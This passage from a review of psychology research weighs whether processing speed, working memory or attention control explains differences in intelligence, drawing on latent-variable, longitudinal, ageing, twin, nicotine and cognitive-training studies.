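- Inhibition: they indicated which way an arrow pointed and ignored the arrows on either side of it.

In each task, the researchers separated a person's general speed across all conditions from the extra time the person needed for each added demand. They used the extra time to measure executive functions. These extra times had no consistent relation with one another, with working memory or with intelligence. Reaction times on two elementary cognitive tasks, matching letters and checking whether a digit had appeared in a short list, correlated with working memory and intelligence at −0.46 to −0.55.

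### Why the results differ

The two studies used the same names for rather different measurements:

| | Conway and colleagues | Frischkorn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Tests of comparing and copying | Reaction times for matching letters and searching memory |
| Attention | What complex span does not share with simple span | Extra time that each added demand costs |
| Ability | Two tests of fluid reasoning | A broad intelligence test that includes speed and memory tasks |

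The broad intelligence test probably correlated more strongly with speed because it included speed tasks. The wide age range may have strengthened the correlation further.

The bigger problem is the measure of attention. Arrows pointing the wrong way slowed people by about 120 milliseconds when they had no warning of where the target would appear, so the task had its intended effect. But people differed much more in their overall speed than in how much the arrows slowed them. The factor for this slowing explained only 7% of the variance in reaction times, while the general factor explained at least 86%.

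Subtracting one reaction time from another usually gives an unreliable score for this reason, as it does with the Hick slope. If both conditions have the same spread, the reliability of the difference is

(average reliability − correlation between conditions) / (1 − correlation between conditions).

If people's times in two conditions each have a reliability of 0.95 and correlate at 0.90, the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.5. Frischkorn and colleagues modelled these differences, or costs, as latent variables, which they describe as virtually free of error. Mashburn and colleagues reply that this doesn't solve the problem, because people's times in the two conditions are so similar that little is left to model.

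Frischkorn and colleagues interpreted a person's general speed on the executive tasks as processing speed. It correlated at 0.77 with speed on the elementary tasks and at −0.55 with intelligence. They acknowledge that it could instead reflect a broad form of attention that even simple tasks require, but they think anyone who says so should specify what that attention does. Explanations based on speed should likewise specify which processes are running faster, since a general reaction-time factor does not show this.

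The studies disagree much less about working memory. In Frischkorn and colleagues' data, working memory correlated with intelligence at 0.95. They did not test speed and working memory as predictors in the same model, but their correlations imply that speed would have a weight between −0.14 and 0.09 in such a model. Working memory would account for nearly all of the prediction, as it did in Conway and colleagues' study. Part of that advantage may arise because the intelligence test included memory tasks.

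Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021), in *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, again found little support for the attention account. General speed factors correlated with fluid reasoning at −0.17 to −0.36, while factors specific to executive processes correlated with it at 0.01 to −0.22. The reasoning tests had time limits, which may have inflated the correlations with speed. The weak correlations for executive processes are a problem for process overlap theory, which gives those processes the main role.

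### The case for attention

Mashburn and colleagues argue that attention is more fundamental than speed and largely explains why speed is related to intelligence. They give little weight to studies that measure attention by subtracting reaction times. In 2021, Draheim and colleagues, including Engle and Mashburn, developed tasks that don't rely on subtraction. The tasks shorten the display time or the response deadline when a person does well and lengthen it when they do badly, and a person's score is the level they reach. Attention control on these tasks correlated strongly with processing speed. When a model included both, only attention control significantly predicted working memory and fluid reasoning.

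These scores are more reliable than the traditional ones, but they still depend partly on speed. People who can do the task with only a brief display or a short deadline get good attention scores, much as they would on an inspection-time task. Including separate speed tests in the model controls only for the kind of speed those tests measure.

In 2007, Heitz and Engle asked people with high and low working memory to identify the middle letter in a row of five, and pushed them to answer faster and faster. When all the letters were the same, the two groups reached their best accuracy equally soon. When the outer letters conflicted with the middle one, people with high working memory reached their best accuracy sooner. If they were faster at everything, they should have had an advantage in both conditions. Mashburn and colleagues conclude that people with high working memory were quicker to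 narrow their attention to the middle letter.

This could also explain why more complex speed tasks predict intelligence better. In the 2020 study by Lerche and colleagues, a general factor of drift rates correlated with intelligence at 0.45, while a factor specific to the complex tasks correlated at 0.68. Mashburn and colleagues suggest that complex tasks require more control of attention. Another possible reason is that complex tasks are more like the problems in an intelligence test.

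In one experiment, Fox and colleagues had people do an inspection-time task while repeating aloud a text they heard through headphones, and told them to give the text priority. Inspection times became longer. The usual correlation also reversed, so that people with longer inspection times scored higher on Raven's matrices. Mashburn and colleagues suggest that this happened because more intelligent people were better at keeping their attention on the text. If so, inspection time is not a pure measure of how fast the brain takes in information. However, the experiment had fewer than 40 participants, so it needs repeating.

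In 2020, Kofler and colleagues varied both memory load and speed. People identified animals or facial expressions and then judged simple sentences. In the harder version, they also had to recall the animals or expressions in order. To slow people down, the researchers sometimes made them infer the answer, for instance by showing a man holding a leash but not the dog. A greater memory load lowered drift rates, but lowering drift rates through inference had no substantial effect on memory. Mashburn and colleagues take this as a sign that speed is a consequence of working memory. But having to infer an answer makes that one judgement harder without changing how fast the person's brain works, so the experiment is only an indirect test of whether a generally faster person would remember more.

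### Executive tasks that measure speed

In *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information*, Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues (2024) challenge the idea that standard executive tasks measure attention at all. They gave 148 adults nine such tasks, three each for inhibition, updating and switching. When they scored inhibition the traditional way, by subtracting reaction times, the three inhibition tasks correlated at only 0.08 to 0.17, and the researchers found no meaningful common factor.

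They then scored every task by the drift rate in its harder condition. The factors for inhibition, updating and switching now correlated with one another at 0.75 to 0.89, and a single common factor could replace all three. Finally, they added a speed factor based on drift rates in three elementary tasks. It predicted the common executive factor with a weight of 1.00, so the executive tasks had nothing in common beyond what they shared with the elementary ones. The speed factor correlated at 0.46 with both intelligence and working memory.

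This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the standard tasks to show that attention matters more than speed, though it doesn't show that attention is unimportant. A weight of 1.00 means that the two factors rank people identically, and the model would fit equally well if the researchers called both of them attention. Drift rates don't settle which name is right. Mashburn and colleagues point out that any mental process that affects how fast evidence builds up, possibly including lapses of attention, should affect drift rate.

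The figure of 1.00 is also uncertain. The model's fit fell slightly short of the researchers' own standards, and 148 people is a small sample for so many tasks. The diffusion model also assumes that drift rate stays constant during a decision, but in tasks with misleading arrows or words, the distraction tends to cause fast errors, which the standard model cannot explain. Löffler and colleagues acknowledge this. They find it hard to believe that people do not differ in executive functions, and they think the tasks may have failed to capture those differences.

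Löffler and colleagues also discuss why Draheim and colleagues found attention to be separate from speed. They suggest that Draheim's speed tests, in which people compared patterns, measured clerical speed, while their own tasks measured reaction and decision speed. They say it is still unclear how far Draheim's attention factor would differ from speed measured with their own tasks. A direct test would give the same people Draheim's attention tasks and Löffler's elementary tasks.

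Working memory again seems to be the better predictor. In Löffler and colleagues' data, it correlated with intelligence at 0.76, compared with 0.46 for speed. From these correlations, the formula gives working memory a weight of about 0.70 and speed only 0.14.

### Noise as a shared cause

More recent work has moved towards explaining speed and working memory together. Sadus's (2025) doctoral thesis at Heidelberg, *Understanding the cognitive basis of individual differences in intelligence*, contains three articles on mental speed and working memory.

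Schubert has also proposed a formal model in which both abilities depend on noise in the brain. She presented it in a keynote lecture at the ISIR (2026) conference, the annual meeting of the International Society for Intelligence Research. The model starts with one quantity, the fidelity with which a person's brain processes information. Low fidelity affects working memory in three ways:

- The person encodes information less precisely.
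- They consolidate it more slowly.
- They find it harder to tell the right memory from similar ones when they retrieve it.

These limits make it harder to bind features together in memory, such as which colour went with which shape. Schubert runs the model on a set of tasks that make different demands on these processes. People with high fidelity do better on all the tasks, so the scores correlate positively even though the model contains no general ability. The model also reproduces the link between speed and ability and the central place of working memory.

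If Schubert is right, speed and working memory both reflect how noisy a person's processing is, so they are not competing explanations. Drift rate depends on noise as well as speed, which fits this view. So far, though, the model shows only that noise could produce the familiar correlations. Mutualism and process overlap theory can also produce positive correlations among tests.

The model does make a new prediction that could help distinguish it from the others. Fidelity can fluctuate over time, and two people with the same average fidelity but different fluctuations should show different correlations among their own abilities across occasions. Researchers could test this by measuring the same people many times.

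### Why reversed arrows fit equally well

A structural model can show that one set of arrows fits the correlations badly, but several sets often fit equally well. In the earlier example, speed correlated with working memory at 0.5 and working memory correlated with reasoning at 0.8. Four possible models imply these correlations between speed and reasoning:

| Model | Implied correlation |
|---|---|
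| Speed → working memory → reasoning | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| Reasoning → working memory → speed | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Speed ← working memory → reasoning | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| Speed → working memory ← reasoning | 0 |

Speed and reasoning correlated at 0.4, which rules out the last model, in which they are unrelated causes of working memory. The other three models fit perfectly. An explanation based on a hidden property of the brain would also fit if working memory measured that property perfectly and the property correlated at 0.5 with speed and 0.8 with reasoning. Testing a million people would make the correlations more precise but would not help choose among these explanations.

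A weight of zero for speed is therefore compatible with the theory that speed causes intelligence. In the first model, speed affects reasoning only by improving working memory, so it adds nothing to a prediction that already includes working memory. Fry and Hale (1996), in *Processing Speed, Working Memory, and Fluid Intelligence*, argued that speed works in this way in people aged 7 to 19. Draheim and colleagues' result could likewise mean either that attention control improves both speed and reasoning, or that speed improves attention control, which then improves reasoning. Conway and colleagues' data make it less likely that speed acts through executive attention, because their measure of executive attention was almost unrelated to speed.

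Mashburn and colleagues accept that researchers could reverse the arrows in Conway's model and use reasoning to predict working memory and speed. They object that this would change the question from which processes best predict intelligence to which ones intelligence best predicts. That is a good reason to keep the original direction when the aim is to predict intelligence, but it is not evidence about causes. To get that evidence, researchers need to find out which ability changes first as people develop, or change one ability and see whether the other changes too.

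## Studies across ages, generations and relatives

Testing the same people more than once can show whether speed or reasoning changes first. If speed improves reasoning, then among children who reason equally well today, the faster ones should reason better in a few years. But good reasoners should not become faster than classmates who started at the same speed.

### Does earlier speed predict later ability?

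Psychologists test this with a cross-lagged model, which needs two measures taken on two occasions. With every score in standard deviations,

later ability = a × earlier ability + b × earlier speed + unexplained change

later speed = c × earlier speed + d × earlier ability + unexplained change

The numbers a and c are stabilities, which measure how consistently people keep their rank. If speed drives ability, b should be above zero and d should not.

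Comparing two plain correlations instead of using the model, earlier speed with later ability and earlier ability with later speed, can mislead when one measure is more stable than the other. Nettelbeck and Young made this comparison in 1990 with 30 seven-year-olds, whose inspection time and IQ they measured twice, about a year apart. Both correlations were 0.4, so they concluded that some other factor might cause the differences in both. Deary calls this conclusion erroneous because the two measures had very different stabilities. Suppose that speed and ability correlate at 0.5 to start with, that ability has a stability of 0.9 and speed only 0.5, and that neither affects the other. Earlier speed will then correlate with later ability at 0.45, and earlier ability with later speed at 0.25, so speed will look like the cause simply because ability scores change less.

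Deary repeated the design in 1995 with more than 100 children, tested at 11 and again at 13. They took a listening version of the inspection-time task, Raven's matrices and a vocabulary test. When he fitted several causal models to the correlations, he found some evidence that the processing abilities behind the listening task contributed to later intelligence, and none for the reverse. The speed theory predicts this result, but a path coefficient estimated from about 100 children has a margin of error of roughly ±0.2.

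A larger study of adults found the opposite. Deary, Allerhand and Der (2009), in *Smarter in middle age, faster in old age*, followed 679 people from the Glasgow area from age 56 to 69. They combined simple and four-choice reaction time into one latent variable for speed and measured ability with the two halves of the AH4. Among people who were equally fast at 56, those who scored one standard deviation higher on the AH4 were 0.21 standard deviations faster at 69. Earlier speed did not significantly predict later ability, and the path was only 0.05, with the wrong sign for the theory.

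Plain correlations would not have shown this result. The stabilities were 0.89 for ability and 0.49 for speed, and ability and speed correlated at 0.49 at the start (counting faster as higher). The model therefore implies a correlation of 0.44 between earlier speed and later ability and 0.45 between earlier ability and later speed. These correlations are nearly equal, as Nettelbeck and Young's were, even though the influence in the model runs only one way.

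Deary and colleagues suggest that able people may benefit more from a little practice, since the participants used the reaction-time device only three times in 13 years, or that they may live in ways that preserve their speed. Neither explanation is certain, because the difference between the two paths was clear in the full data (p = 0.008) but not among the 414 people who completed every test (p = 0.078). The study was also unlikely to detect an effect of speed on later ability, because ability at 56 already accounted for 79% of the variance in ability at 69, and anything speed had contributed in childhood would have been part of the score at 56.

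Results from Swedish twins, tested up to five times over 16 years, were mixed. Finkel and colleagues reported in 2007 that earlier speed influenced later memory and spatial ability. Speed had no significant effect on later verbal ability, which instead influenced later speed. They measured speed with clerical tests, such as matching symbols to digits, which are more complex than reaction-time tasks.

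An unmeasured cause can also produce cross-lagged paths. If poor health lowers ability scores a few years before it lengthens reaction times, ability will predict later speed without affecting it. Likewise, in Deary's study of schoolchildren, a factor that influenced speed before ability could make speed predict later ability without affecting it.

### The developmental cascade and white matter

Children become faster, hold more in mind and reason better as they grow up. Fry and Hale proposed a cascade in which greater speed enlarges working memory, which in turn improves reasoning. In *Processing Speed, Working Memory, and Fluid Intelligence*, they tested 214 people aged 7 to 19. Speed accounted for nearly three-quarters of the improvement in working memory with age, and speed and working memory together accounted for almost half of the improvement in reasoning. Faster people also had larger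 working memories after Fry and Hale adjusted for age, so age alone does not explain the link.

Fry and Hale's later review, *Relationships among processing speed, working memory, and fluid intelligence in children* (2000), concluded that all three abilities develop along a similar time course and that the correlation between speed and intelligence does not seem to change with age. De Alwis, Hale and Myerson (2014), in *Extended cascade models of age and individual differences in children's fluid intelligence*, considered adding secondary memory to the cascade, because research on adults had suggested it also matters for reasoning. Secondary memory is the ability to retrieve information a person is no longer actively holding in mind.

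If all three abilities improve together, it is hard to tell which improves first, and the 1996 study compared children of different ages instead of following the same children. In *Longitudinal evidence linking processing speed to the development of reasoning*, Kail, Lervag and Hulme (2016) point out that most of the evidence for the cascade had this weakness. They tested 277 children, aged 6 to 13, three times over two and a half years and again linked processing speed to the growth of reasoning.

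The cascade from speed to reasoning may begin in the brain's white matter, the fibres that connect distant regions. Their fatty insulation develops throughout childhood and makes signals travel faster. In 2013, Ferrer and colleagues scanned 103 people aged 6 to 18 and found that a chain from white matter to speed to reasoning fitted their data. *A watershed model of individual differences in fluid intelligence* proposes the same order, with differences in many fibre tracts contributing to differences in speed, which then contribute to differences in fluid reasoning. The speed measures were the average and variability of each person's reaction times on simple tasks.

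Studies of old age have found similar results. Deary and colleagues cite evidence that reaction time partly explains the link between healthy white matter and general ability. They also cite a brain-imaging study in which the white matter areas associated with good performance on a symbol-copying test overlapped by 72% with those associated with general ability. That overlap would appear whether white matter improved speed, which in turn improved ability, or improved each separately.

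Most of this work measured people only once, so, like the models of working memory, it cannot show which factor causes which. In 2017, Wendelken and colleagues used repeated scans and found that stronger connections between frontal and parietal regions in childhood predicted how reasoning developed afterwards. The stronger connections came before the later development in reasoning, but this does not show that speed links the two. Better connections could help different regions work together on a problem without making simple reactions any quicker.

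### How much of the decline with age is shared with slowing

Fluid reasoning declines from early or middle adulthood, and reaction times lengthen. Salthouse first proposed his theory to explain this decline. It holds that when people process information slowly, they lose early results before they can use them. Much of its support comes from comparing people of different ages. In a 1997 meta-analysis of 91 studies, Verhaeghen and Salthouse estimated that 71 to 79% of the age-related variance in mental abilities was shared with processing speed.

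Such percentages are easy to misread because anything that correlates with age can produce them. If grey hair correlated at 0.8 with age and had no link of its own to reasoning, it would still "share" 64% (0.8²) of the age-related variance in reasoning. A stricter method is to test whether slower people reason worse than others of their own age. Grey hair would fail this test. *Disentangling the Effects of Processing Speed on the Association between Age Differences* (Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, 2019) used this method with 223 people aged 18 to 61. Age correlated at 0.49 with reaction time and −0.33 with intelligence, and reaction time accounted for about 72% of the link between age and intelligence. Age explained hardly any of the link between reaction time and intelligence.

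Speed therefore passes the stricter test. But the 72% needs only two facts, that older people are slower on average and that slow people of any given age tend to have lower scores. Neither means that the people who slow down most lose the most ability. To find that out, researchers have to follow individuals, and the results vary enormously:

| Who was compared | Ability | Share in common with speed |
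|---|---|---|
| People of different ages, 91 studies | Various | 71–79% |
| People of different ages | Other Wechsler subtests | 85% |
| The same people as above, over time | Other Wechsler subtests | 4% |
| Older people, over four years | Memory | 37% |
| Older people, over four years | Fluid intelligence | 28% |
| Scots, from age 70 to 82 | General ability | 81% |

The fall from 85% to 4% comes from a single study by Zimprich in 2002. He analysed the same participants both ways, measuring speed with the Wechsler symbol-copying test. The 4% figure is probably too low, since people change little over a few years and measurement error can be larger than the change. The 85% figure mixes individual slowing with other differences between age groups, such as schooling.

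The strongest longitudinal result uses inspection time. Ritchie, Tucker-Drob and Deary (2014), in *A strong link between speed of visual discrimination and cognitive ageing*, tested members of the Lothian Birth Cohort 1936 at about 70, 73 and 76. Inspection time performance correlated with fluid intelligence at 0.46, but changes in the two correlated at 0.78. Deary, Cox and Okely (2024), in *Inspection time and intelligence*, added tests at 79 and 82. The correlation between changes in inspection time and changes in general ability rose to 0.90, and was still 0.86 when they left the other speed tests out of the measure of general ability. They think the longer period gave a more reliable estimate because people had declined further. The 0.78 and 0.90 correlations come from the same cohort, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Only 431 of the original 1,091 participants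 returned at 82, and they tended to be healthier and more able than those who left.

A correlation of 0.90 between changes in inspection time and changes in general ability is remarkable for a task that involves looking at two lines and answering at leisure, but it does not show which decline causes the other. Inspection time at 70 slightly predicted the later decline in general ability, and general ability at 70 predicted the later decline in inspection time about equally well (both associations were just under 0.2). Inspection time also had little or no connection with the decline of particular abilities, such as vocabulary or spatial reasoning, beyond their share in the general decline. We would expect this if an ageing brain or body were impairing every ability at once, or if a loss of speed were doing so.

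### Which part of a reaction time ages

Schubert and colleagues used the diffusion model to find out whether the older people among their 223 participants gathered evidence more slowly, were more cautious or had longer non-decision times. The table gives correlations with each part of the model, along with the timing of the brain's later responses, which they had recorded in 122 people:

| Measure | Correlation with age | Correlation with intelligence |
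|---|---|---|
| Drift rate | −0.07 | 0.39 |
| Boundary separation (caution) | 0.28 | −0.31 |
| Non-decision time | 0.62 | −0.40 |
| Latency of later brain responses | 0.35 | −0.85 |

Drift rate, the model parameter most consistently related to intelligence, hardly differed with age. Non-decision time and brain latency mediated the link between age and intelligence. The more intelligent people in this sample were also less cautious, meaning they needed less evidence before deciding, and had shorter non-decision times, which most studies have not found. A general speeding-up would produce this pattern, so the finding slightly weakens the earlier case against one. Age explained about a quarter of the correlation between caution and intelligence and almost none of the other correlations with intelligence.

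The study used only two tasks, matching letters and searching memory for a digit, so its result might not apply to other tasks. *Do Non-Decision Times Mediate the Association between Age and Intelligence* (von Krause, Lerche and colleagues, 2020) used 18 tasks with words, numbers and shapes, half of which took people around three seconds per answer. In most of its analyses of 123 adults aged 18 to 62, non-decision time again accounted for older people's lower scores.

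In 2022, von Krause, Radev and Voss fitted the diffusion model to data from more than a million people who had done an online sorting task. Average reaction times began to lengthen at about 20, but drift rate began to fall only at about 60. The slowing before then was due to greater caution and longer non-decision times. The participants were volunteers who did one kind of task, but the sample is so large that chance is an implausible explanation.

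These findings are hard to reconcile with a simple speed theory. Fluid reasoning starts to decline decades before 60, while drift rate is still level, so drift rate cannot explain that decline. Non-decision time predicts ability inconsistently among people of the same age, which would be strange if it were the kind of speed that matters for intelligence. The processes that make one 30-year-old reason better than another may not be the ones that decline first with age.

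Time limits could explain part of the puzzle. Both Heidelberg studies used the Berlin test, and every part of it is timed, so an older person who writes slowly could lose points without reasoning any worse. Von Krause and colleagues pointed out that if time limits do matter, non-decision time should matter most for the test's speed tasks and less for its reasoning tasks, which have more generous limits.

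The results from the Lothian cohort come from people over 70, whose drift rate (the speed of evidence-gathering) may also be falling. The results could therefore hold for late old age even if slower evidence-gathering has little to do with the decline before 60.

### Changes between generations

Scores on intelligence tests rose through most of the twentieth century, by about three IQ points a decade in many countries. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after the psychologist James Flynn, who documented it. If speed were the main source of intelligence, people should have become faster too.

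In 2004, Nettelbeck and Wilson tested whether faster processing explains the rise in IQ scores across generations by comparing children who attended the same Australian primary school in 1981 and 2001. The later children did better on a vocabulary test, but their inspection times were about the same. Assume that IQ rose by six points, or 0.4 standard deviations, over those 20 years, and that a gain of one standard deviation in speed raises IQ by half a standard deviation. Inspection time would then have had to improve by 0.8 standard deviations to produce the rise, and even a small study should detect a change that large. So something other than speed must be able to raise test scores, and schooling and familiarity with tests are obvious candidates. Psychologists disagree about whether the rise reflects a gain in g. If it does not, the result is weak evidence on whether speed contributes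 to g.

Researchers disagree more heatedly about whether people have become slower. In the 1880s and 1890s, Galton measured the simple reaction times of thousands of visitors to his London laboratory and found an average under 190 milliseconds. Silverman reported in 2010 that most modern studies find averages well above that, often over 250. In 2013, Woodley, te Nijenhuis and Murphy combined these results, used the correlation between reaction time and g to convert the slowing into IQ points, and estimated that g had fallen by more than 13 points since Victorian times. They argued that better schooling and nutrition had raised scores on particular skills while general ability declined.

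Critics such as Dodonova and Dodonov replied that the old and new figures are not comparable. Laboratories used different signals, response keys and numbers of practice trials, and tested different kinds of people. Modern computers also add a delay, because the screen and the keyboard or mouse take time to respond. Woods and colleagues measured these delays in 2015 and subtracted them. After this correction, their 1,469 participants averaged 213 milliseconds, which leaves a much smaller gap. Woodley's group answered that the Victorians were still faster after such corrections.

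People's reactions may have slowed somewhat, but a difference of 20 or 30 milliseconds between instruments more than a century apart is weak evidence of it. The case for converting that difference into IQ points is weaker still, because it assumes that reaction times differ between generations for the same reason they differ between people within one generation. That assumption is unsafe, since the Australian children's test scores rose while their speed did not.

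### Twins and shared genes

Twin studies are another way to test whether speed causes IQ or IQ causes speed. Researchers correlate one twin's speed with the other twin's IQ and compare identical pairs, who share all their genes, with fraternal pairs, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If speed causes IQ, one twin's speed can predict the other's IQ only as far as the twins resemble each other in speed, whereas if IQ causes speed, the prediction is limited by how much they resemble each other in IQ.

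*Perceptual speed does not cause intelligence* (2005) applied this reasoning to 2,012 related people from Australia and the Netherlands. After allowing for measurement error, inspection time correlated with non-verbal IQ at −0.44 and with verbal IQ at −0.33. Genetic differences accounted for 57% of the variance in inspection time, 83% in non-verbal IQ and 77% in verbal IQ. If genes are the only reason twins resemble each other, the figures for non-verbal IQ lead to these predictions:

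| Explanation | Correlation between one twin's inspection time and the other's IQ: identical pairs | Fraternal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Speed causes IQ | −0.25 | −0.13 |
| IQ causes speed | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| The same genes affect both and nothing else links them | −0.44 | −0.22 |

The models in which speed affects IQ, or IQ affects speed, both fitted the actual data poorly. A model in which the same genes influence both fitted best. Given these heritabilities, the genetic influences on inspection time and non-verbal IQ would have to correlate at about 0.64 in absolute value to produce the whole observed correlation.

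The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports. In the models, the speed that might cause IQ is a person's inspection time with random error removed. But some lasting differences on the task may come from a knack for it that is unrelated to speed elsewhere in the brain. If genes affected a more general speed, and that speed raised IQ, the twin correlations would look like those of shared genes even though speed was the cause. The models do count against the simpler claim that whatever makes a person good at inspection time also raises their IQ.

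Wright, Geffen and colleagues tested 184 identical and 206 fraternal twin pairs, aged 16 on average, on inspection time, two-choice reaction time and several IQ subtests. To describe the overlap among these measures, they needed three narrower group factors as well as a general factor.

Genome-wide studies look for genetic overlap without relying on twins. They estimate how strongly each of many common genetic variants is associated with reaction time and with test scores, then how closely the two sets of effects correlate. In 2018, Davies and colleagues did this with samples of about 300,000 people each and found a genetic correlation of only about 0.2 between quick reactions and general ability. The reaction-time measure was a few rounds of a card-matching game. Random error in such a short test should not lower the genetic correlation much, because the calculation compares only the genetic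 part of each measure. The correlation is more likely to be low because reactions in a simple game depend on different processes from inspection time.

A genetic correlation between speed and intelligence is compatible with almost every explanation of the link between them. A variant that improves the brain's connections could speed up reactions and, separately, make reasoning easier. It could also improve reasoning only by making people faster, or make people faster only by improving their concentration. In each case, researchers would find the variant associated with both traits.

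## Experiments that change people's speed

Experiments can distinguish between explanations that fit the same correlations, because the researcher decides who gets faster. If speed produces ability, people sped up by a drug or training should also solve harder problems, whereas they should only become faster if something else, such as attention, produces both. The ideal experiment would run the same mind at two speeds and change nothing else. This is possible with an AI model but not with a person, so psychologists have instead used nicotine, which shortens reaction times slightly, and practice at rapid visual tasks.

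### What a good experiment needs

The treatment has to make people noticeably faster on several tasks, because someone who improves on only one may just have learned that task. The outcome should be the score on an untimed reasoning test, since faster people would reach more items on a timed one even if they reasoned no better. Neither the participants nor the people testing them should know who received the real treatment, because anyone who expects to do well may try harder.

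The study also needs enough people to detect the gain that the speed theory predicts, which is

gain in IQ points = 15 × b × speed-up

where the speed-up is in standard deviations and b is the effect of one standard deviation of speed on ability. If a correlation of 0.5 between speed and intelligence came entirely from speed raising ability, b would be 0.5. Suppose that everyone takes an intelligence test twice, once with the treatment and once without, and that the two sets of scores correlate at 0.85. The difference between a person's two scores then has a standard deviation of about 8.2 points, and an 80% chance of a significant result requires roughly (2.8 × 8.2 / gain)² people:

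| Speed-up (standard deviations) | Expected gain | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 points | 940 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 points | 240 |
| 0.5 | 3.75 points | 40 |
| 1.0 | 7.5 points | 12 |

A treatment with a small effect on speed therefore needs a study far larger than is usual in this field.

### The nicotine patch experiment

The most direct test so far is *Faster, but not smarter* (Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, 2018), a double-blind experiment that compared nicotine skin patches with placebo patches. According to the conference version, *Faster equals smarter?*, 47 people took part in both conditions. They did intelligence tests and the Sternberg task, in which a person memorises a short list and then decides whether a given item was on it. The researchers also recorded the latency of the P3 brain response.

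| Measure | Effect of nicotine | F(1,43) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Shorter | 5.29 | 0.026 |
| P3 latency | Shorter | 7.32 | 0.010 |
| Intelligence tests | Not significant | 3.25 | 0.078 |

Nicotine therefore made people faster, and the change in the P3 suggests that it sped up their mental processing as well as their movements. Schubert and colleagues concluded that the results contradict theories in which greater speed causes greater intelligence. They suggested that structural properties of the brain affect both speed and intelligence.

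The study's chance of detecting a gain depends on how much faster people became. Based on the F value for reaction time, the average improvement was about 0.34 standard deviations of the individual changes (√5.29 / √47). Assuming that people's reaction times in the two conditions correlated at 0.8, that equals 0.21 standard deviations of the differences between people. With b at 0.5, the expected gain is 1.6 IQ points. A study of 47 people would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting a gain that small, and an 80% chance would have required about 210 people. If reaction times were much less stable and correlated at only 0.5, the expected gain would be 2.5 points and the chance of detecting it about 55%.

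The experiment was a better test of the strongest claims about brain timing. A year earlier, the same group had reported a correlation of −0.89 between g and the latency of the brain's later responses. On the same assumptions, nicotine shortened P3 latency by about 0.25 standard deviations. If latency in general shortened by that much and the whole correlation were causal, IQ should have risen by 3.3 points, and the study had about an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size. With the more believable correlation of −0.59 from the group's later work, the expected gain falls to 2.2 points and the chance of detecting it falls to 45%.

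The intelligence result is also less clear than "no effect" suggests. An F of 3.25 corresponds to a difference of about 2.2 IQ points between the conditions, which is larger than the 1.6-point gain predicted from the reaction times, but it doesn't show which condition scored higher. If people scored higher on nicotine, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 4.6 points, and the result would fit the speed theory well. If they scored lower, the interval would run from about −4.6 to 0.2, and the predicted gain would be very unlikely.

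A defender of the speed theory could also object that a nicotine patch produces the wrong kind of speed. It briefly changes the brain's chemistry, whereas lasting differences between people may come from how their nerve fibres developed. Speed might also have a gradual effect, by letting a quick child take in more from each lesson for years, and no patch could reproduce that. These objections are a reasonable defence of a theory about development, but they defend Salthouse's theory about losing early results less well, because in that theory extra speed should help straight away.

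### Does nicotine speed up perception?

Earlier experiments had seemed to favour the speed theory. Stough, Mangan and colleagues (1994), in *Smoking and raven IQ*, found that people scored higher on the advanced version of Raven's matrices in a session when they smoked than in one when they did not. But people know whether they have just smoked, so their expectations could have affected the scores. Smokers may also do worse than usual when they go without cigarettes, in which case smoking would only bring them back to normal. Bates and Eysenck found some evidence against this second possibility. In *A comparison of the information processing rates of non-smokers and cigarette-deprived smokers*, they tested 88 people and found no significant differences in reaction time, inspection time or intelligence between non-smokers and smokers who had gone at least two hours without nicotine.

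In 1995, Stough's group found that inspection time was shorter after a cigarette containing 0.8 milligrams of nicotine than after sham smoking or no smoking. In the last third of a second experiment's 480 trials, inspection times were again shorter with nicotine than without smoking. Thompson, Wilby and Stough (2002) note in *The effects of transdermal nicotine on inspection time* that a drug that blocks the brain's nicotine receptors impairs inspection time. Faster finger movements cannot explain these changes, because inspection time does not measure how quickly people respond.

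Nicotine may still not make perception faster in any simple sense. Vangkilde, Bundesen and Coull (2011), in *Prompt but inefficient*, gave 24 young non-smokers nicotine gum or a placebo on different occasions and scored only the accuracy of what they reported from brief displays. The researchers then used a mathematical theory of visual attention to separate two quantities. One is the perceptual threshold, t₀, the display time below which a person takes in nothing. The other is processing speed, C, the rate at which the person takes in information after that. For a single item, the theory gives

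chance of seeing the item = 1 − exp(−C(t − t₀))

where t is the display time. Nicotine improved the threshold but slowed the processing that followed. It also made people worse at selecting relevant items, and it left the capacity of their visual short-term memory unimpaired. A group of 24 smokers showed the same pattern.

These effects can change performance in opposite directions. Suppose nicotine lowers someone's threshold from 20 to 15 milliseconds and their processing speed from 50 to 42 items per second. With a 30-millisecond display, their chance of seeing an item rises from 39% to 47%. With an 80-millisecond display, it falls from 95% to 93%. A task with very short displays could therefore show an improvement in someone whose perceptual processing had slowed. Vangkilde told ScienceNordic that earlier studies had pushed people to answer as quickly as possible, which distorted the results.

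Vangkilde and colleagues' sample was small and they used gum instead of patches, so their result does not overturn the finding that patches shortened P3 latency. But it does show how hard it is to tell which kind of speed nicotine changes. *Meta-analysis of the acute effects of nicotine and smoking on human performance*, which combined 41 double-blind studies, found that the significant benefits were small, at 0.16 to 0.44 standard deviations. People responded faster on working-memory tasks after nicotine, but there was no significant gain in accuracy. If faster processing enlarged working memory, accuracy should have improved too, although the effect might have been too small to detect.

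### Training speed in the ACTIVE trial

Practice can change performance on a speed task far more than nicotine does. The largest test was the American ACTIVE trial (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly), which randomly assigned 2,802 people aged 65 to 94 to one of four groups in 1998 and 1999. Three groups each trained in one skill (speed, memory or reasoning) for up to ten 60- to 75-minute sessions over five or six weeks, and the fourth received no training.

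People in the speed group searched for and identified objects on a computer screen. Whenever someone mastered a level, the program made the task harder by showing the objects for less time, adding distractions or requiring the person to do more things at once. The reasoning group learned strategies for finding the pattern in a series of letters, numbers or everyday events, and the memory group learned techniques for remembering lists and stories.

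The table shows the gains immediately after training, compared with the untrained group. The unit is how much one person's scores usually vary between test sessions, and positive numbers are improvements.

| Training | Speed test | Reasoning tests | Memory tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.46 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Reasoning | 0.00 | 0.48 | −0.01 |
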